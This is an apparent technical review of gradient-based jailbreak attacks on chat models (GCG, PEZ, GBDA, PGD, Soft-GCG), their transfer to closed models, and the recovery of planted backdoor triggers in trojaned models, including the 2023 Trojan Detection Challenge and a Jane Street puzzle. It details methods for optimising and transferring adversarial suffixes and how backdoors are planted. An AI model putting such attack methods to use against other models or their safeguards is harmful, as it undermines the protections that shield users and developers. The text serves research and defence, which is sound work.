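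Filters that judge meaning depend less on how the attacker writes the prompt. In the Qwen2.5-7B test, Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, reduced PAIR's success rate from 57% to 32% when it checked the prompts and to 24% when it checked the answers. An experimental output filter reduced PAIR's success rate to 3%. Checking the answer has an advantage because a harmful answer must contain the harmful content, whether the prompt was gibberish or fluent. However, Mazeika and colleagues caution that a compromised model could help the user by encoding its output.

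## Searching for hidden triggers in language models

In the tests on chat models, any suffix that made the model comply counted as a success. A defender who suspects that someone has tampered with a model has a harder task, because only one string, or a handful, is correct.

A trojan, also known as a backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as one with two modes:

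p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) otherwise

An attacker can fine-tune an open model on pairs of triggers and outputs, then upload the result to a public repository. An attacker can also put poisoned documents on web pages that a developer later uses as training data. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model seems normal. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) points out that adversarial suffixes, unlike triggers, mostly exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.

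A defender may know the output, perhaps a destructive command found in a log, but not the trigger. The trigger makes this output very probable, so the defender can search for a prompt P that minimises −log p(output | P). In principle, PEZ suits this task because it needs only the model's weights and the output, and it returns a string that someone could have typed. If that string is the trigger, the defender can block it. Suri adds in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that knowing the exact trigger could help trace the poisoned training data back to its source.

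### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

A 2023 NeurIPS competition tested this idea. The organisers, several of whom later developed HarmBench, fine-tuned two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model to produce 100 target strings, with ten triggers for each string. One trigger, an innocent sentence about investing part of one's income, made the model write a command that alters a system file.

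Participants received the altered model, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. According to the competition's page on CodaLab, they could submit 20 guesses per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long.

The organisers scored the entries on two measures, both based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between two texts. BLEU takes the shares of a text's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four that also occur in a reference text, and multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty if the text is too short. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formula for recall on one target as

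Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers and X is the set of guesses. Each planted trigger therefore counts with its best match among the guesses. The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), is the average BLEU score between the model's output for a guess and the target string. The average of recall and REASR determined the ranking.

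### Forcing the output with the wrong string

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. The planted trigger is "My aunt keeps three bee hives behind the station", and the target is a command that deletes a folder. A search returns the string "lantern ]] Tuesday copper vel sonnet", which makes the model produce the target command. Someone who never runs the model guesses "My aunt keeps three old cats behind the sofa", which produces an ordinary continuation.

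| Submission | BLEU with the planted trigger | BLEU of the output with the target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found string | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Guessed sentence | 0.35 | 0 | 0.18 |

The found string shares no words with the trigger, so its recall is zero. The guess shares 6 of its 9 words, 4 of its 8 pairs, 2 of its 7 triples and 1 of its 6 sequences of four, which gives (6/9 × 4/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.35.

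If a defender mistook the found string for the trigger and blocked it, the sentence about the aunt would still produce the command.

### What PEZ and the other entries scored

Maloyan and colleagues report these scores for the smaller model. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
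| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |

PEZ failed on both measures. Its REASR of 0.052 means that at most about 5% of its strings produced their target exactly. The true share may be zero, because outputs that share only some words with the target also raise the score. Its recall of 0.105 doesn't indicate partial success either, because Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental matches. Someone who wrote such sentences without running the model, and produced none of the targets, would average 0.07 to 0.085 across the two measures, about the same as PEZ's 0.079.

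The test was harder for PEZ than an ordinary trojan would be. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the organisers had used a form of adversarial training to stop PEZ and GCG from finding triggers easily. Tuning raised GCG's REASR score from 0.068 with its public code to 0.987 for Straznickas and colleagues, who won this track. No comparable result exists for a tuned version of PEZ, so its score is weak evidence of what the update rule could achieve with more effort.

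Straznickas and colleagues credit much of their success to a different loss. The usual loss averages over the target's tokens, but a single improbable token is enough to derail the output. If four target tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5, the same as for four tokens at 0.5 each. In the second case every token has a probability of 0.61 and the model will produce the target. In the first, the last token has a probability of only 0.18, and the model will probably choose another. They replaced the average with a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the worst tokens:

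mm(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n) = (1/ω) log((1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓᵢ))

With ω = 1, the uneven losses score 0.79 and the even ones 0.50, so the search now selects the string that works. Better settings also cut the average time to force one target from 120 to 17 seconds. The rules allowed two days on one A100 graphics card, and a full entry of 1,600 strings would take about 53 hours at the old speed but under 8 at the new one.

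### Was it easy to force the targets?

Maloyan and colleagues write that a high REASR was relatively easy to reach, even with simple evolutionary searches that use no gradients, and that most participants came close to 100%. This was not true of PEZ or any other standard method in the table. Suri's account also suggests that reaching a high REASR took some work. His first attempt, which built triggers from left to right, had a combined score below 2 out of 100, and a lightly modified GCG scored about 20. He reached 56 by starting each search from triggers already known for other targets and adding every new success to the pool of starting points.

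He finished ninth of 26 on the smaller model, and nearly all his strings worked. Since nobody's recall exceeded 17%, the eight teams above him must have forced nearly all the targets too. So "easy" fairly describes the task for perhaps a third of the teams, after some tuning and with help from known triggers that a real defender would not have.

The low recall is much harder to dispute. Straznickas and colleagues forced their own system to produce every target, but report that nobody correctly identified the planted triggers. Suri tried to improve his recall by continuing to search after the first success and submitting the strings with the best perplexity scores, because the known pairs had very good perplexity scores. His recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range achieved by random sentences.

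### Why a low loss does not identify the trigger

The loss measures how strongly a string forces the output. It contains no information about which strings the attacker used in training, and many strings can have the same low loss. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them forced a given target, about 10¹⁷ strings would still force it, besides the ten that the organisers planted.

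The planted triggers usually do not have the lowest loss, so a stronger optimiser would not solve the problem of finding them. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of them, and in the practice version at 5.5%. From the rest, it moved to strings that forced the output even more strongly. Fifty steps reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice one. They also tried several changes to the loss to favour the planted strings, but none worked.

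Searches for one target often turned up others. Suri found that his half-finished strings produced the outputs of trojans he was not looking for, and Straznickas and colleagues sometimes turned a known trigger into a working string for an unrelated target in one to three steps. They suspect that fine-tuning linked the trojans inside the model. If so, some strings that force an output exist only because of the trojans, even though they look nothing like the triggers.

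Forcing a model to produce an output does not prove that it contains a trojan. GCG made Vicuna reproduce most of the AdvBench strings, though nobody had planted triggers for them. A defender would have to show that the suspect model is much easier to force than a clean one.

### Trigger recovery in 2025 and 2026

Later work tries to add the information that the loss lacks. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a follow-up contest held that year with chat models, each of which had one universal trigger that made it answer harmful requests when added to any prompt. Contestants again found other strings that broke the models' safety training. Bhasin and colleagues conclude from the two contests that methods such as PEZ and GCG struggle to reconstruct real triggers, and they propose checking each candidate by altering it. They expect a real trigger to keep working after small changes, such as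 different capitals or an added punctuation mark, and an accidental string to stop working. For larger changes, such as adding "Be concise", one passage in their paper expects real triggers to keep working and another expects them to stop, so it is unclear how a defender should interpret the result.

Searches for triggers can also use the model's internal activations. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for triggers that make a classifier choose the wrong class. A word like "wonderful" also pushes a film review towards "positive", but legitimately. To exclude such words, they reject candidates whose activations resemble those of clean examples from the target class. Their method builds the trigger one token at a time from a list of promising single tokens and does not use gradients.

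*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports good results for a discrete search of this kind. It recovered 25 to 27 out of 30 for a three-token trigger in several settings, and the paper describes its lead over UAT and other baselines as particularly large for that trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied CSO to models that generate text and compared it with a method labelled ML. The table adds up its results across models and datasets:

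| Planted trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Two tokens | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Three tokens | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

The two-token total covers only one of the two datasets. Each individual result is out of 10 for one-token triggers, 20 for two-token and 30 for three-token, so the figures probably count recovered tokens rather than whole triggers. Either way, the choice of objective made a large difference. But these triggers are far shorter than those in the 2023 contest, so there are far fewer strings to search. A search that builds a trigger token by token also needs each part to have some effect on its own.

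Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, so they get candidate triggers from the model's own outputs. Fine-tuned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, they often write out a complete example, including the trigger. The scanner, which does not require the defender to know the target, collects 510 outputs, extracts the phrases that recur, and tests each one for signs of a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the randomness of the output.

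They also found that an incomplete trigger often works. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model with a five-token trigger, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. A defender who only wants to know whether a model is compromised can therefore succeed by finding part of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a Llama-2 model, though none of them set off the trojan. Those phrases would have scored zero for forcing the output, but they point a human investigator toward the trigger.

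### When the defender does not know the output

In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with four trojaned models and did not reveal their outputs. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies them as a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B and three models with DeepSeek-V3's 671-billion-parameter design. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants attacked them with GCG.

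On the warm-up model, they exaggerated the differences between its weights and the original model's until it began to recite the golden ratio in words. They then searched for strings that produced this output. All five strings they list contain some form of "pi", and four of them worked. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays Jane Street's answers, which give the real trigger as the first 15 digits of pi. Prompt optimisation did point to the cause in this case. It probably helped that the trojan was broader than Jane Street had intended and often reacted to any mention of pi, so the working strings had something in common.

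The same approach misled them on the large models. They guessed that each trojan made its model repeat a certain word endlessly, and GCG found strings for all three. Their control tests seemed to confirm the guesses, since the search did much worse when they swapped the words between models or used the original DeepSeek-V3. But the first model's real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and its hidden behaviour was to work out the next board. Three people solved that model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The controls showed that the strings depended on something specific to each altered model, but this could have been a side effect of the fine-tuning rather than the trojan.

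## Whether adversarial suffixes transfer between chat models

An outsider attacking a closed chat model needs a suffix that transfers from an open one. The two main comparisons did not measure whether PEZ suffixes transfer, so this is unknown. Zou and colleagues ran PEZ on Vicuna and Llama-2 but tested only GCG's suffixes on other models. Mazeika and colleagues optimised PEZ suffixes separately for each open model and reported no PEZ results for the closed ones.

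There is some reason to expect little transfer, because for most models in HarmBench, PEZ suffixes did no better than the direct request even on the model they were optimised for. PEZ roughly doubled the success rate on Koala 13B, so suffixes optimised on that model would be the natural ones to test on others.

### Optimising one suffix on several models

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on several models at once to find suffixes that transfer. At each step, GCG has to combine the models' gradients to produce one shortlist of token swaps for all of them.

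For each position, GCG multiplies the embedding matrix E by the gradient g, which gives one estimate per vocabulary token. If two models have the same tokeniser, a given estimate refers to the same token in both, so GCG can add the estimates:

combined score = E₁g₁ + E₂g₂ + …

Suppose the first model's estimates for three candidate tokens are −3, −1 and 0.5, and the second model's are 2, −1.5 and −2. The sums are −1, −2.5 and −1.5. The second token has the lowest, and therefore best, total, although it isn't the best token for either model alone. GCG also limits the length of each gradient before adding the gradients together, then measures the candidates' actual losses on all the models. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on the earlier ones.

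PEZ uses the gradient g itself, which has one entry per embedding dimension. Vicuna-7B has 4,096 dimensions and Vicuna-13B has 5,120, so their gradients cannot be added. Even when two separately trained models have the same number of dimensions, the same entry usually represents different things in each. Pairs such as Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B are an exception because both started from the same LLaMA model and probably still have similar embeddings.

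One could adapt PEZ to optimise a prompt against both Vicuna models at once by joining each token's embeddings from the two models into one vector of 9,216 numbers. The soft prompt would then consist of vectors of that length. Projection would replace each one with the nearest token's joined vector, and each model's gradient would update that model's part of the soft prompt. This version would still require the models to share a tokeniser, and Zou and colleagues did not test it.

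That requirement also restricts GCG. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) could not optimise a suffix on Llama 2 together with Gemma or Starling, because their tokenisers differ. The restriction applies only to the search, since the finished suffix is ordinary text that any model can split into its own tokens.

### GCG suffixes on closed models in 2023

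Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on these two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They used 25 harmful requests for each search and 388 others for the test. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
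| Written instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The ensemble counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes or the joined one works, so the attack gets up to four attempts while the direct request gets one. The fairest comparison is the single suffix from the Vicuna and Guanaco models, which succeeded on 47.4% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4, still far above the direct request. On Claude 2, even the ensemble worked on only about eight of the 388 requests.

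People also cite two other sets of figures from the same paper, neither of which matches its table of results. Its introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

Joining the suffixes raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did not raise it on GPT-4. Since each of these rates comes from only one or two suffixes, some of the differences may be due to chance in the search.

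Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have found that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its imitator than between independent models. If this explains the results, suffixes from a model that imitates Claude should work better on Claude. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models, but the average does not show whether they worked better on Claude.

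### Lower rates in HarmBench

HarmBench also includes a transfer version of GCG, with suffixes optimised on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models. The next table compares this version with the direct request on closed models, in per cent, for all 400 text requests and for the 200 standard ones.

| Model | Direct request, all | Transferred GCG, all | Direct request, standard | Transferred GCG, standard |
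|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 16.5 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 9.3 | 22.3 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude 1 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

The suffixes' own contribution shrank much more than the overall success rate, which fell by about half, from Zou and colleagues' 46.9% to 22.0% on GPT-4 0613. In 2023 the ensemble added 38.9 percentage points to the direct request's rate, while here the suffixes added one. On contextual requests, they lowered the rate from 52.0% to 47.5%.

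Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- HarmBench averages over all the prompts it tries and does not count a request as a success just because one of them worked.
- Its judge is a trained classifier, while Zou and colleagues mainly checked for refusal phrases.
- Zou and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had also warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so the companies may have trained later versions to resist such suffixes.
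- The source models differ, with Llama 2 in place of Guanaco.

The ensemble explains only part of the gap, since single suffixes added about 21 to 27 points on GPT-4 in 2023. Neither study varied the other factors separately. Later training against the attack cannot fully explain the gap, because the suffixes added 14 points on standard requests for GPT-4 Turbo 1106, the newer of the two GPT-4 versions in HarmBench.

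The results for Claude are especially hard to interpret because a low attack success rate may reflect content filters as well as the model. Zou and colleagues thought that a filter in Claude's chat interface, but not in its API, might have blocked some prompts. Mazeika and colleagues report that the APIs for Claude and Gemini also had filters, which they could not switch off.

HarmBench also tested readable prompts that TAP had written against GPT-4. These succeeded more often than GCG's suffixes on Gemini Pro (31.2% compared with 18.0%) but less often on Claude 1 (1.5% compared with 12.1%).

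### Overfitting to the source models

During the search on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, Zou and colleagues tracked how well the current suffix worked on black-box models. The loss fell sharply and transfer improved over the first half of the 500 steps, but in the second half the loss levelled off and transfer got worse.

Zou and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting. Early in the search, a swap may lower the loss through something many chat models share, such as their response to an instruction. Once these improvements run out, the search can lower the loss further only by exploiting details of the four source models. Long PEZ prompts similarly improved the match with CLIP without improving the generated picture. The evidence is from a single run, and Zou and colleagues note only that stopping earlier helps in some cases.

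Choosing the suffix with the lowest loss is therefore a poor way to find one that transfers, although Zou and colleagues chose all three of theirs this way. It would be better to choose the suffix with the highest success rate on another open model that was not used in the search.

Optimising on several models should reduce overfitting, because a swap that helps only one of them gets a lower combined score. A HarmBench result fits this idea. On Orca 2 7B, which was not a source model, the transferred GCG suffixes worked on 82.4% of standard requests, while suffixes optimised on Orca 2 itself worked on 56.0%. Since Orca 2 and the newer Vicuna models started from Llama 2, the result may not extend to less closely related models.

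Zou and colleagues also noticed that suffixes optimised on more requests and models tended to have some recognisable structure. One contained a readable phrase that roughly asked the model to begin by restating the request affirmatively. Such a phrase could work on many models because they have all learned to follow instructions.

### The dispute over universal suffixes

Meade and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes transfer reliably, using 13 open models. They repeated the search on three of the 2023 combinations of source models and produced three suffixes for each. They measured how much each suffix improved on the direct request alone, counting any decrease as zero, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

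The suffixes transferred to some models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to OpenChat-3.5. They transferred worst to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, which were trained on preferences between alternative answers. The average gain was zero for Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

Suffixes optimised on either of the preference-trained models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, did not transfer to the other. The three suffixes optimised for Llama2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points, or one of the 25 test requests. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both models failed on every request. In these cases the search had found nothing to transfer, so poor transfer is hard to distinguish from poor optimisation.

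These results are compatible with the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, found little transfer to GPT-4, and do not claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist. They object to the word "universal". By their standard, a method is reliable if most runs find a good suffix, and transfer is consistent if a suffix works on most other models. Zou and colleagues report the better of two suffixes or the combined success of four, which shows what a persistent attacker can achieve but not what to expect from one run. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, makes the milder claim that such suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

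The test may have understated success somewhat, because the models could write only 64 tokens per answer. An answer that would have become harmful only after that limit would have counted as harmless.

HarmBench also shows that preference training does not always block transfer. Baichuan 2's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness, but the suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna still raised the success rate on Baichuan 2 7B from 14.0% to 64.0% on standard requests. Llama 2's resistance may therefore come from something more specific than the general type of training. Meade and colleagues did not test Baichuan 2 7B.

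Their other main finding is that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming robust to adversarial suffixes. They fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on conversations with answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, almost the same as Llama2-7B-Chat's 0.0%, so a developer who tested only direct requests would miss the difference in robustness. GCG found suffixes faster and more often for models trained on example answers than for preference-trained ones, and suffixes from other models transferred more easily to the models trained on example answers.

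*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) still describes these suffixes as "often transferable" and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer. One of them concerns the prompt without the suffix, so transfer seems to depend partly on the request as well as on the pair of models. Zico Kolter, one of GCG's developers, is a co-author.

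### A less rigid target

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) attributes poor transfer partly to the target string. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with exact words, which the model might never otherwise produce, even when it complies. Models also format responses differently, for example in whether they bold step headings. A search that has to match every token of the target therefore fits the prompt to one model's wording and formatting.

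Their method changes the prompt to state the desired opening in plain words, and limits the loss to the first few tokens of the target. They also place the optimised tokens before the request, so these are not strictly suffixes. They optimised 100 tokens on 20 HarmBench requests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source model, then tested them on all 200 standard requests. The table shows the average ASR over three runs, in per cent.

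| Target model | GCG | Shorter loss only | Stated opening only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 24.8 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 20.3 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 10.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 35.0 | 63.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Average | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |

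Most of the increase comes from stating the opening in the prompt. The shorter loss did not help by itself, but it may help with the more resistant models when combined with the stated opening. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the rate from 4.7% to 21.0%, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 8.1 and 7.4 points. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model, the shorter loss barely changed the average (49.3% without it and 49.9% with it).

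The main comparison lacks a control with the written opening but no optimised tokens, which would show how much the search contributes. In 2023, a similar instruction alone raised the success rate on GPT-4 only from 8.0% to 13.1%. Newer open models such as Qwen2 might follow such an instruction more readily.

Transfer to GPT-4 was also weaker than the average suggests. Yang and colleagues tested the November 2023 version, which HarmBench includes as GPT-4 Turbo 1106, using the same standard requests and classifier. In HarmBench, requests with no suffix succeeded 7.0% of the time, so the 5.8% for ordinary GCG is no evidence of transfer, and the new method's 13.5% is a gain of 6.5 points over that baseline. HarmBench's own GCG suffixes, optimised on four models, reached 21.0%. Using several source models may therefore help as much as changing the target, although the implementations differ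 in other ways.

Transfer also depends on the requests tested. The same optimised prompts worked on GPT-4 in 59.4% of cases on AIR-Bench 2024, whose requests are based on regulations and company policies, but in 15.4% on a set of requests from real attacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a windowed perplexity filter would still detect their prompts.

### Evidence on newer models

Even a shared origin does not guarantee that adversarial prompts transfer between models. In the August 2026 preprint *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues studied merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model. They optimised prompts on the original model and tried them on merged versions that refused every direct request. GCG succeeded in 11.0 to 23.5% of cases, depending on the model family, and Yang and colleagues' method in 24.5 to 37.0%. A GCG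 ensemble ranged from 0.4 to 43.6%.

Zhe and colleagues also developed a search for suffixes that work across a whole model family. These suffixes transferred well between merged models with the same origin, but much less well to families built on a different pretrained model. Although the preprint is recent, all six families it studied come from open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

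None of these studies reports transferring a suffix to a closed model released in 2025 or 2026. Their figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are for versions from 2023 and early 2024, so they do not show whether transferred suffixes work on current systems. Anyone measuring this today would need new suffixes from recent open models, because developers have had years to train against the published ones. Closed models are also harder to study because, as Meade and colleagues point out, outsiders do not know what filters or system prompts are used with them.

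## Later gradient methods and a 2026 re-test

In the 2023 test on chat models, GCG and AutoPrompt, which evaluate swaps of real tokens, beat PEZ and GBDA. PEZ and GBDA use relaxation, which replaces the choice between separate tokens with a continuous range of values that gradient descent can move through. Some newer relaxation methods match GCG, so relaxation itself is unlikely to be why PEZ and GBDA did worse.

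### Relaxation error

A relaxed prompt can take values that don't correspond to any text. Relaxation error is the difference between the loss at such a value and the loss of the real prompt the search returns.

Suppose tokens A and B have one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 2, and the loss for an embedding p is (p − 1)². Each token alone has a loss of 1. An equal mixture has the embedding 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a loss of 0, so a relaxed search stops there. Replacing the mixture with either token, as a hard prompt requires, raises the loss back to 1.

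The error can also make the search miss a better token. Suppose a token C has the embedding 1.7. Its loss is 0.49, the lowest of the three. A search that starts with equal weights on all three tokens and takes small gradient steps reaches a loss of zero at 45.7% A, 25.6% B and 28.7% C. Picking the token with the largest weight then returns A, which has the same loss as B and a higher loss than C.

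PEZ cannot get a low loss from a mixture of tokens because it computes every loss at real tokens. Starting from A with a learning rate of 0.1, it raises the soft prompt by 0.2 per step, and after five steps the nearest token is C. The loss at C, 0.49, is the loss of a prompt that someone could type. PEZ then starts to flip between A and C, but C remains saved as the best prompt.

A relaxed search computes the gradient at the point it is about to move, whereas PEZ computes it at the nearest token. The relaxed search's steps are therefore more reliable than PEZ's, but its loss values are less reliable.

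### GBDA and the Gumbel-softmax

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA to make text classifiers fail by changing a few words of an input. GBDA stores a score Θ for every vocabulary token at every position and converts the scores into weights with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

w_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

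Here i is the position, j is the token, g is random noise and T is a temperature. The model receives the mixture Σ_j w_ij e_j at position i, where e_j is the embedding of token j. If the noisy scores of two tokens differ by 1 and all other tokens have negligible weight, the two weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and the higher-scoring token gets more than 99.99% at T = 0.1.

The temperature determines how much GBDA can lower the loss by mixing tokens. If A and B have equal scores in the two-token example, the loss averaged over the noise is 1/3 at T = 1. As T falls, nearly every sample becomes almost pure A or pure B, and the average approaches the true value of 1. But a very low temperature makes the weights insensitive to small changes in the scores, so the gradient carries little information.

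After the search, GBDA draws real tokens according to the probabilities it has learned. Some draws fail because the optimised loss is only an approximation, so Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts per input and stopped at the first that fooled the classifier. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5% and took about 20 seconds per text.

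GCG did not exist yet, so other groups made the comparisons with it. In the 2023 test, GBDA did far worse than GCG. A classifier is an easier target than a chat model because any wrong class counts as a success, while an attack on a chat model has to make it produce a particular sequence of tokens.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, returned to the Gumbel-softmax with a temperature that falls during the search. Their method, Soft-GCG, had a higher success rate than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and took about 2.5 minutes, compared with GCG's 81 minutes on the same hardware. They also tried PEZ and say it underperformed, but give no figures.

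The evidence for Soft-GCG's success rate is weak because success was measured by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. In another experiment by Cakar and colleagues on the same model, a GCG suffix succeeded on 76% of requests when measured this way, but on none when assessed by two stricter judges. Even with no suffix, 39% of requests counted as successes under the list. Soft-GCG's success rate also fell with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 57.7% with one billion parameters to 33.6% with four billion and zero with 12 billion. Larger models may resist the attack better, but Cakar and colleagues note that Gemma 3's very large vocabulary also makes the search harder.

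### Mixtures with a limit on how mixed they are

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, optimise the mixture weights directly. Each row of a matrix X holds the weights of all tokens at one position. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each step has the form

X ← Π_entropy(Π_simplex(X − α∇L(X)))

where α is the learning rate and the two Π functions are projections. The name of the method, projected gradient descent (PGD), fits better here than it does for PEZ, because the set of all mixtures is convex, although the entropy projection then removes the middle of that set.

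The simplex projection restores valid weights after a gradient step by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero. If a step leaves four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, subtracting 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Many tokens drop out this way. In one example on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the search narrowed a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens to about 10 per position.

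The entropy projection limits relaxation error through a measure of how mixed a position is:

G = 1 − Σ_j X_ij²

G is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. With a limit of 0.18, the most even mixture of two tokens allowed is 90% and 10%. In the two-token example, this raises the lowest loss the search can reach from 0 to 0.64, much closer to the true loss of 1. Geisler and colleagues' projection only approximates the limit at each step, but repeated steps eventually enforce it.

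PGD also checks its results on real tokens. After each update, it picks the token with the largest weight at every position, runs the model on the resulting prompt, and saves that prompt if its loss is the lowest so far. If the search goes too long without an improvement, it restarts from the saved prompt. A mixture with a misleadingly low loss can therefore waste steps, but PGD chooses which prompt to save using only losses measured on real tokens.

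The chosen tokens may change when they are written as text, because the tokeniser may split that text differently. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses PGD, therefore converts the tokens to text and tokenises it again. In GBDA's tests, re-tokenising changed about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack.

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 AdvBench prompts with Vicuna-7B. The last column multiplies the reported speed by 60.

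| Method | ASR after 60 seconds (%) | Steps per second | Steps in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87 | 28.2 | about 1,690 |
| GCG | 83 | 0.3 | about 18 |
| GBDA | 40 | 29.3 | about 1,760 |

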